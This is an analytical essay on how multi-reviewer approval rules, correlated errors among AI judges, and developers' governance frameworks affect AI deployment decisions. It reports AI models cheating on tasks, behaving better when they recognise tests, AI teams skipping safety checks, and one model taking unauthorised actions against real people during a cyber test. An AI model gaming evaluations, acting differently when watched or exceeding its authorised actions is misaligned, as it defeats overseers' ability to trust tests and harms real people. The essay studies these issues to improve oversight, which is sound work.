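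The gain in cancers detected is probably somewhat smaller than 627, because a first reader deciding alone would also have recalled some women whom the arbitrators cleared. Arbitrators cleared about 17,000 women whom one of the readers had wanted to recall. It is unknown how many of them had cancer, since only recalled women had further tests. If one in 200 did, arbitration missed 85 cancers and spared about 16,900 healthy women a recall. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the loss ratio. The cancers that only the second reader caught also tended to be smaller and less aggressive, so finding them early may have mattered less.

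Taylor and Potts (2008) reached a similar conclusion in a review that pooled 17 comparisons of single and double reading. In general, double reading led to more cancers being found and more women being recalled. Double reading with arbitration increased the odds of finding a cancer by 2 to 15 percent and reduced the odds of a recall by 4 to 8 percent. The effect on recalls varied widely between studies, partly because some programmes let either reader recall a woman and others didn't.

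### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The check is independent if the second nurse works out the drug and dose without help. It is primed if the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, for instance by announcing the dose and asking for confirmation.

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Their paper, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, reports that hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5 percent of the 3,563 and an independent check for only 1 percent, or 36 doses. The remaining checks were incomplete or missing. An audit that counted signatures would have found excellent compliance, even though so few checks were independent.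 Where policy required a double check, doses that received one were about as likely to contain an error as doses that didn't.

The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checking works. It does suggest that primed checking adds little when it is mandatory. When nurses chose to do an optional double check, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower. Choosing to check may make people more attentive, or careful nurses may be more likely to choose to check, and the study can't separate these explanations.

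A randomised trial gives better evidence that a second person can help. Douglass and colleagues (2018) put 43 pairs of nurses through a simulated emergency that contained two planted errors. When one nurse checked, 9 percent of pairs noticed that the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33 percent when both nurses checked. For a vial containing the wrong drug, detection rose from 54 to 100 percent. If two nurses each caught errors independently at the single-check rates, they would catch about 17 percent of the wrong doses and 79 percent of the wrong vials, so their mistakes can't have overlapped much. With only 43 pairs, the true benefit could be much smaller or larger, and the nurses knew that someone was watching.

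The mandatory checks resemble a deployment review in which the test team presents its conclusion and asks the other reviewers to sign. In the shared-judgment model, *c* would then be close to 1, so the extra signatures would add almost no protection.

### When extra layers reduce safety

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argues that extra layers of protection can do harm. He describes three ways in which adding guards might make nuclear sites less secure.

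Adding a layer of guards can itself cause a failure, because each new guard could be the insider who helps thieves get in. If one guard in a hundred would help thieves, and one is enough, a site with five guards has about a 5 percent chance of employing such a person, and a site with twenty has about an 18 percent chance. For AI deployments, this risk comes more from giving people access than from giving them votes. Under unanimity, a corrupt reviewer can't approve an unsafe AI system alone, but anyone with access to an unreleased model may be able to leak or steal it.

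Sagan's second concern is shirking. Guards may relax because others are on duty, much as people in the laboratory checked less when they shared the job. The third is overconfidence, where people take more risk because they trust the backup, as managers did with the space shuttle Challenger's second seal. A developer might likewise cut its own testing because a review board will look at the system later. In the running example, submitting twice as many unsafe systems would cancel the benefit of replacing one reviewer with a two-of-three panel.

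The political scientist Martin Landau's 1969 case for redundancy depends on the layers failing independently. In 1983 an Eastern Air Lines jet left Miami after mechanics had fitted parts to all three of its engines without the rubber rings that keep the oil in. All three engines lost their oil, and the crew landed safely only because they managed to restart one. The extra engines gave little protection because the mechanics had made the same mistake on each of them.

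Airlines kept the extra engines, but for long flights far from an airport, US rules now restrict the same mechanic from doing the same work on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft during one maintenance visit. BreastScreen Norway similarly has two radiologists judge each mammogram independently before they discuss any disagreement. Sagan's argument is therefore strongest against layers that are supposed to be independent but aren't. Enforcing independence addresses repeated mistakes, and it can reduce shirking if reviewers can't see each other's conclusions. It does little about overconfidence, because a developer may rely even more on a board that it knows to be good.

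### How far the evidence applies to AI

The findings about how people behave transfer best. AI reviewers probably accept colleagues' answers, as nurses do, and are swayed by earlier votes, as drug experts are, since nothing about either group suggests that it is unusually prone to this. The direction of the trade-off in the mutual funds should also hold, because it follows from simple probability unless people fully adapt to the rule.

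The FDA's committees are the closest match to a deployment review. They review difficult, unfamiliar products, and the company seeking approval supplies most of the evidence. But drug companies test their products on patients, using trial methods that regulators have refined over decades, and an approved drug remains the same molecule. Developers of AI models have less settled tests, and they can change a model or connect it to new tools after approval. An AI model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, a problem radiologists don't face when they examine a tumour.

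The size of these effects is a poor guide to AI approvals, because the other institutions review many similar cases and learn how at least some of them turned out. A radiologist in the English programme reads at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Further tests soon show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and many of the missed cancers are found within a few years. An AI developer might release a handful of major models in the same period, each unlike the last, and may never find out whether a particular approval was wrong.

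Suppose a developer reviews ten systems a year, one of which is unsafe. Over ten years, a two-of-three panel with the running example's error rates has a 33 percent chance of making no wrongful approvals, and a unanimous panel has a 92 percent chance. A decade with none would therefore be only weak evidence that the developer had a unanimous panel, even if someone could recognise every wrongful approval. The FDA study covered 215 approved drugs and still couldn't establish whether withdrawals had fallen.

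Developers could get better evidence by testing their reviewers on cases with known answers. British radiologists already do this with old mammograms whose outcomes are known. AI developers could mix in models with planted flaws and count how many the reviewers approve. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the test would probably make reviewers look better than they are, but it would give a first estimate of *b*. Giving the same models to several reviewers separately would also show how often they miss the same flaws.

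## AI models as reviewers and the evidence reviewers share

It is easier to measure how often AI reviewers miss the same flaws than how often people do, because researchers can cheaply give thousands of identical cases to dozens of models. The results matter for deployment decisions because developers increasingly use AI models to grade test transcripts, test other models and summarise results for the people who vote. If the models miss the same flaws, everyone who relies on them will tend to miss those flaws too.

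### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in three sets of answers. In the first, 349 models each answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions; in the second, 71 models each answered 14,042; and in the third, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

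Among the 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same developer matched more often, by 7 percentage points in the larger set and 2 in the smaller one. Accuracy made a bigger difference in the smaller set. Based on the paper's regression, two models from different companies that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average would match about 74 percent of the time.

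Picking the same wrong answer isn't quite what matters in a deployment review. Two reviewers who both wrongly approve a system have necessarily given the same answer, so we need to know whether they go wrong on the same systems. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

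Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two yes-or-no reviewers who are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of cases by chance, which leaves 18 points of possible agreement above chance. If they actually agree on 91 percent, they have 9 of those 18 points, so their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

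Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by capability and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. A developer that upgrades all its AI reviewers may therefore get fewer errors from each one, but using several may add less protection.

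Similarity between models also distorts grading. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' real accuracy. One grader from the Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71 percent and a more accurate Llama model at 67 percent. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. In their tests, graders gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same developer. More accurate models were scored too low, because a grader can't give credit for a right answer when its own answer is wrong. A developer that uses its best model to grade a weaker one of its own can therefore expect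 the grades to be too generous, while an older model may underrate a more accurate successor.

### What a panel of models adds

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent models.

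The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the majority vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, although nobody could have identified that member without an answer key. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

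Ambiguous sentences can't explain much of the overlap, although some shared "errors" could be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. Even on items where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent ones. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since each of the three most similar pairs came from two companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

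Newer models' errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On 400 comparisons from a general benchmark, the three were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Their majority vote was right 93 percent of the time, but would have been right 98 percent of the time if judges with the same average accuracy had made independent errors. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the majority vote was right 68 percent of the time, while the individual models averaged 71 percent. Ten smaller judges, built from five open-weight models (which anyone can download), had an error correlation of only 0.21 but were much less accurate.

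In the shared-judgment model, all reviewers repeat one judgment with some probability and otherwise judge separately. The table uses 0.56 for that probability and the running example's error rates for each reviewer.

| Panel | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Two of three, independent | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| Two of three, correlation 0.56 | 15.8% | 93.2% |
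| Unanimity of three, independent | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| Unanimity of three, correlation 0.56 | 11.6% | 82.5% |

Requiring unanimity among three such models prevents almost half of the wrongful approvals a single reviewer would make, but it lets through 14 times as many unsafe systems as unanimity among three independent reviewers. Adding a hundred more models with the same overlap couldn't bring the share of unsafe systems approved below 11.2 percent. The correlation comes from comparisons of chatbot responses. I know of no measurement from deployment decisions, where it could be higher or lower.

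Other studies of model judges find small gains from adding judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) combined two to five models that rated the sentiment and toxicity of texts. Bias fell as models were added, and the second model reduced it the most. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) concludes that the overlap in judges' errors matters more than the number of judges.

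*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) shows that agreement among AI judges can be a poor sign of accuracy. The judges predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its customers to see which does better. They agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the real results. Requiring unanimity from panels of two different models improved the predictions a little, but the panels then reached a verdict in only 21 percent of cases.

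### Majority, veto and unanimity among models

AI reviewers often approve outputs they should reject, so a majority vote misses many bad ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 models to check the outputs of other models. A majority vote caught 19.2 percent of the bad outputs. When four votes were enough to reject an output, the panel caught 30.9 percent of the bad outputs and still accepted 95.5 percent of the good ones.

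Letting any four members jointly veto an output is the same as requiring 11 approvals out of 14. This stricter quorum helped, but the panel still approved 69 percent of the bad outputs, and good outputs were only 1.4 times as likely to be approved as bad ones. Changing the quorum can't help much when a panel's members all tend to approve the same bad outputs.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested unanimity on 492 database queries written by AI models. They ran each query on ten test databases to check whether it was correct, then asked panels of one to six models to approve or reject it. Some single judges accepted nearly every correct query but also more than 60 percent of the incorrect ones. Panels of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but also fewer correct ones. The screening models predict this trade-off. The study tested only unanimity, so it can't show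 whether a majority rule would have done better.

Panels that included the two strongest models were often among the best of their size, while those with weaker models tended to do badly. One of the weaker models, Code Llama, was no better than chance at judging its own queries.

Models may also disagree for reasons that add little information. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used three models to check claims about answers to questions on office documents. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5 percent of the claims, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7 percent. The paper argues that the three are not redundant and that a majority vote evens out their differences in strictness.

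But Claude and GPT disagreed on only 11.1 percent of claims, and Claude's pass rate was 9.9 points higher, so GPT passed only about 0.6 percent of all claims that Claude failed. Requiring both to approve would therefore give almost the same verdicts as GPT alone. The two models behave much like one reviewer with two different cutoffs. Before counting them as separate safeguards, a developer should check whether the more lenient one catches anything the stricter one misses.

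### AI teams that leave safety to someone else

When AI agents divide a job among themselves, each may leave safety to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the program should catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders.

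With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for another two. When the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on a different task, is therefore a poor predictor of how a team will behave.

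The sepsis teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases, but the difference shrank to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing. This suggests that most of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which also leads people to check less when they share a monitoring job. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

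Srinivasan and colleagues tested some teams in which coders couldn't finish a part of the program until a reviewer had approved it. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another and the manager reviewing everything. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements consistently closed the gap, and neither did a group chat.

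The most reliable remedy was for the manager to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and also to write a safety specification for the whole team. Either change alone helped less consistently. Appointing a safety lead worked mainly by getting the team to test the program and fix the problems they found. The specification barely affected testing, and probably worked by making the coders' choices more cautious.

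These agents were all Claude models, and they were building systems rather than approving them. The result is still a good reason to make one AI reviewer responsible for testing the complete system, instead of assuming it is safe because reviewers approved each part.

### When the model recognises the test

Reviewers who judge separately can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same flawed evidence. Suppose an AI model summarises the test results for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and omits the worrying finding from one in ten summaries of unsafe systems. If the three then treat those systems as they would treat safe ones, a unanimous panel approves 0.1 × 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 8.0 percent of unsafe systems, instead of 0.8 percent. The reviewers could avoid this by reading the original results, unless those are misleading too.

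Test results can mislead if the model under review recognises that it's being tested and behaves better than usual. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the model changed its behaviour as a result. But AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

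*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own figures from the model's system card, the safety report released with it. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during audits and scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The score was high enough to count in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. An AI judge gave the scores, so this measurement also depends on an AI reviewer.

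cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's guidelines ask its models to behave the same whether or not they think they're being tested. If a model did so, recognising tests would do no harm. Without an estimate of the effect, reviewers can't tell how much to discount a clean result.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how models behave when told they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2, given a task with a tempting way to cheat, cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered cheating only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used one task, and peralice calls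 the findings very tentative.

If those rates held in general, a reviewer who ran 20 independent trials would see no cheating in about one in 4,000 such sets of trials at the higher rate, and in 23 percent of them at the lower rate. Running more trials of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests, but it may behave differently in use.

Unsafe systems that recognise a test also limit what any panel can learn from it. In the earlier example of shared evidence, a test report looked clean for 95 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of unsafe ones, so a clean report favored safety by a factor of 9.5. If 30 percent of unsafe systems recognise the test and behave exactly like safe ones, a clean report favors safety by a factor of only 2.7, and even a perfect panel should refuse at any higher loss ratio.

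A second team with its own tests might not help much. If no unsafe system recognised the tests, two independent clean reports would multiply the odds that a system is safe by 90. If the same 30 percent of unsafe systems recognise both sets of tests, the factor is 3.2, and no number of further tests could raise it above 3.3.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing bad behaviour because the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by AISI. To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the test, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting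 were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently went ahead in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### Mixing models, people and evidence

A panel can gain more from mixing different kinds of models than from mixing models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size on the general benchmark, from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3 percent alone.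 On the safety comparisons, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3 percent compared with 68.0 percent for those three.

Under unanimity, a weak third reviewer can block many safe systems, even if its errors are independent. In the running example, suppose two leading models have a correlation of 0.56, and the third reviewer is a small model whose errors are unrelated to theirs but which approves 65 percent of safe systems and 35 percent of unsafe ones. Compared with a panel of three leading models, wrongful approvals fall from 11.6 to 4.5 percent of unsafe systems, but the share of safe systems approved falls from 82 to 56 percent. The change is worthwhile only at a loss ratio above about 3.8. If the third reviewer were just as independent but had the usual error rates, the panel would approve 2.6 percent of unsafe systems and 77 percent of safe ones.

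A person might be that third reviewer. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the panel of nine models was worth. The comparison is biased in people's favor because the annotators' majority defined the correct answers, and the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. Kohli leaves open whether panels that combine people and models would do better than panels of models alone. A person who reads only an AI model's summary would probably lose much of this independence.

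People can also help by checking a small set of cases carefully enough to establish the right answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using such a set to measure each model's accuracy and identify the errors the models share, and then choosing the voting rule before applying it to new cases. The planted flaws that could test human reviewers would also work for testing the models.

There is less research on separately gathered evidence. After the cybersecurity incident, Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A panel that read only one report might not have known that the explanation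 was in dispute. This single case doesn't show how many wrongful approvals a second investigation would prevent.

In theory, the most valuable addition is evidence that doesn't depend on whether the model recognises a test, such as records of how it behaves in limited real use. Suppose these records look clean for 95 percent of safe systems and half of unsafe ones, whether or not they recognise tests. The records are then much weaker evidence than a test report would be if models couldn't recognise tests. Yet adding them to one clean test report raises the factor in favour of safety from 2.7 to 5.1, while a second clean test report raises it only to 3.2.

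## What AI developers and governments have written down

At most large AI developers, executives decide whether to release a model, after hearing from safety specialists. None of the frameworks described here sets a quorum. Anthropic's framework comes closest to a unanimity rule, because it names two approvers, and in some cases four. At OpenAI, one person decides. Governments mostly require developers to explain their own decisions, although in 2026 the US government blocked some uses of new models.

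### Anthropic: two approvals, sometimes four

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 centres on a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of the company's models and its safeguards against them. Internal specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for weak arguments and missing evidence. The draft and the criticisms go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two approve the report and decide on any deployment or development plans that depend on it. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of the board.

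On a natural reading, this is a unanimity rule with two members. In the running example, two independent reviewers who must both approve a system let through 4 percent of unsafe ones. But the CEO and the officer read the same report, written by their own staff. If they share a single judgment with probability 0.3 and otherwise judge independently, they approve 8.8 percent. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree, or who appoints the officer. An officer appointed by the CEO may find it hard to refuse something the CEO wants.

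The board and the Trust must also approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is marginal risk, meaning the argument that the company's models add little to the danger other developers' models already cause. If each body counts as one reviewer and the chance of a shared judgment stays at 0.3, the two extra approvals reduce the share of unsafe systems approved from 8.8 to 6.1 percent and the share of safe ones from 84 to 73 percent. The extra approvals are worthwhile if the loss ratio is above about 4.

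It makes sense to require extra approvals when a decision relies on marginal risk. The marginal risk argument resembles the "replacement logic" in Falk and colleagues' experiments, where people excused a harmful choice because somebody else would have made it anyway. The argument may be correct, but an executive who wants to launch a product has a motive to believe it. The policy's weakness is that it doesn't specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role, the condition that triggers the extra approvals. If the CEO and the officer judge this, they also decide whether they need anyone else's approval.

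The full procedure applies to Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months rather than with each release. If Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks are significantly greater. The officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't require the same round of criticism and double approval for these separate analyses. A release between reports could therefore get a less thorough review than the report that later covers it.

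### Outside review at Anthropic

External review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the report's public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The CEO, the officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that too much is missing. This is a polyarchy, since any one of them can act alone, but here that action triggers more scrutiny instead of a release. An unnecessary review takes some time and money, so a low threshold makes sense.

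Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Both changes take some control away from the executives whose work the reviewers assess.

The reviewers can't block a deployment. They receive the report within a week after it goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Usually the CEO and the officer have already approved it by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this. Until it does, an outside objection can influence the next decision more easily than the current one.

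The terms are otherwise fairly strong. Reviewers see almost everything, with redactions only for legal reasons, and can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. They must also have reasons to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income shouldn't qualify. But Anthropic may send different sections to different reviewers, so only one outsider might examine a particular hazard, which brings back the weakness of relying on a lone specialist.

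### Why Anthropic loosened its commitments

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping the risks of its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. A February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

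Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. These promises are hard for outsiders to check or enforce, because Anthropic itself judges whether either situation exists and admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

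The tests have also become less decisive, so decisions depend more on who makes them. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### OpenAI: advice to one decision-maker

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence,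 or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest changes.

The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then makes the final decision. The same person appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the group's recommendation doesn't require a majority. The framework also lets leadership act without the group, on the grounds that the group has no power to "filibuster".

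In the terms of the screening models, this is a single reviewer with an adviser. Suppose the group is as accurate as one reviewer in the running example, and the CEO accepts every favorable recommendation but reverses a random 10 percent of the unfavorable ones. The share of unsafe systems approved then rises from 20 to 28 percent. A CEO who refuses some systems the group would have approved could lower that share instead. The framework allows both, so the error rate depends more on the CEO than on the rule.

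The group does have binding powers over what it reviews. It approves the descriptions of how each kind of harm might come about, and it decides whether a deployment falls under the framework when this is unclear. FDA committees have less control, since the agency decides which drugs to send them. However, OpenAI reminds the group to avoid delay, by asking it to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, but gives no similar reminder to avoid wrongful approvals.

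OpenAI's board sits above the CEO and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could also delay a release. The board therefore holds a veto, but a release goes ahead unless the board steps in. Under Anthropic's marginal-risk rule, a release waits until the board and the Trust have approved it. This difference matters most when directors are busy or hear about a problem late. Reversal is also a poor remedy for some deployments, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

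OpenAI has its own marginal-risk rule. It may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework split experts. Several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily, but the revision also made it possible to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic's version adds approvers before the decision, while OpenAI's adds conditions and a public announcement, which lets outsiders object, but perhaps only after the release.

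A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. It covers disasters starting at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* covers those with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It refers readers to the older framework for who decides on deployment, and OpenAI (2026) calls that framework the foundation of its approach.

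The newer document adds that when OpenAI accepts a risk, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. For models under EU law, it must reassess the risk if it has good reason to think that the basis for accepting it has been materially undermined. This ties an approval to the reasons behind it, which helps when a developer keeps adding tools to a model after release.

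### The rewrite that OpenAI promised

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its *Preparedness Framework*. It acted after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early tests suggested that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building.

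OpenAI seems not to have replaced its April 2025 framework by early December, so that text remains the published statement of who decides. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under that framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework still in progress that would build towards safety cases. These are structured, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare.

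The company has changed its practices more than its approval rule. It now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. This would add a safety check well before release, because at that stage the risk comes from what the model might do inside the company.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes another checkpoint. Automated detectors watch models during training and testing and pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Few of the written rules are this clear that unresolved doubt requires a pause.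 The announcement doesn't specify whether one team can insist on a pause when the other two want to continue.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, partly because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The framework does require OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. But under the general rule, the CEO would also decide whether the specified safeguards are adequate for development to resume.

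An advisory group also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, the advisory group would keep its formal powers but might have less evidence to review.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, their job is to independently evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. The assessors supply evidence to others but don't approve releases.

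Critics say the assessors can see too little. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Safety researchers told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling a different promise, made under the White House Accord.

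The objection matters for error rates because even an independent assessor who can't run new tests can only use the information in the company's own results.

### Four other developers

The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI published in 2025 give less detail about procedure, though later versions may differ. Google DeepMind required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before a model that had reached one of the company's danger thresholds could be generally released. The February 2025 version listed three internal councils that might review the company's plans but joined them with "and/or", so it is unclear whether one approval or three are needed.

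At Microsoft, executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, received the test results with a recommendation and made the final decision. At Meta, specialists assessed the risk that remained after safeguards. A leadership team could then approve the release, ask for more information or require stronger protections. As at OpenAI, specialists advised and executives decided, but neither Microsoft nor Meta specified how executives should decide when they disagreed.

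xAI put more emphasis on naming a "risk owner" for particular hazards, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. That fits the experimental evidence that people act more reliably when a task is clearly theirs. It doesn't settle whether the owner of a hazard can stop a release, and an owner without that power is an adviser.

### Government review before release

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering how they review risks before deployment, and to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. It doesn't require anyone in government to approve a model, but the state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that left every decision to its CEO could probably comply if it described this arrangement and followed it.

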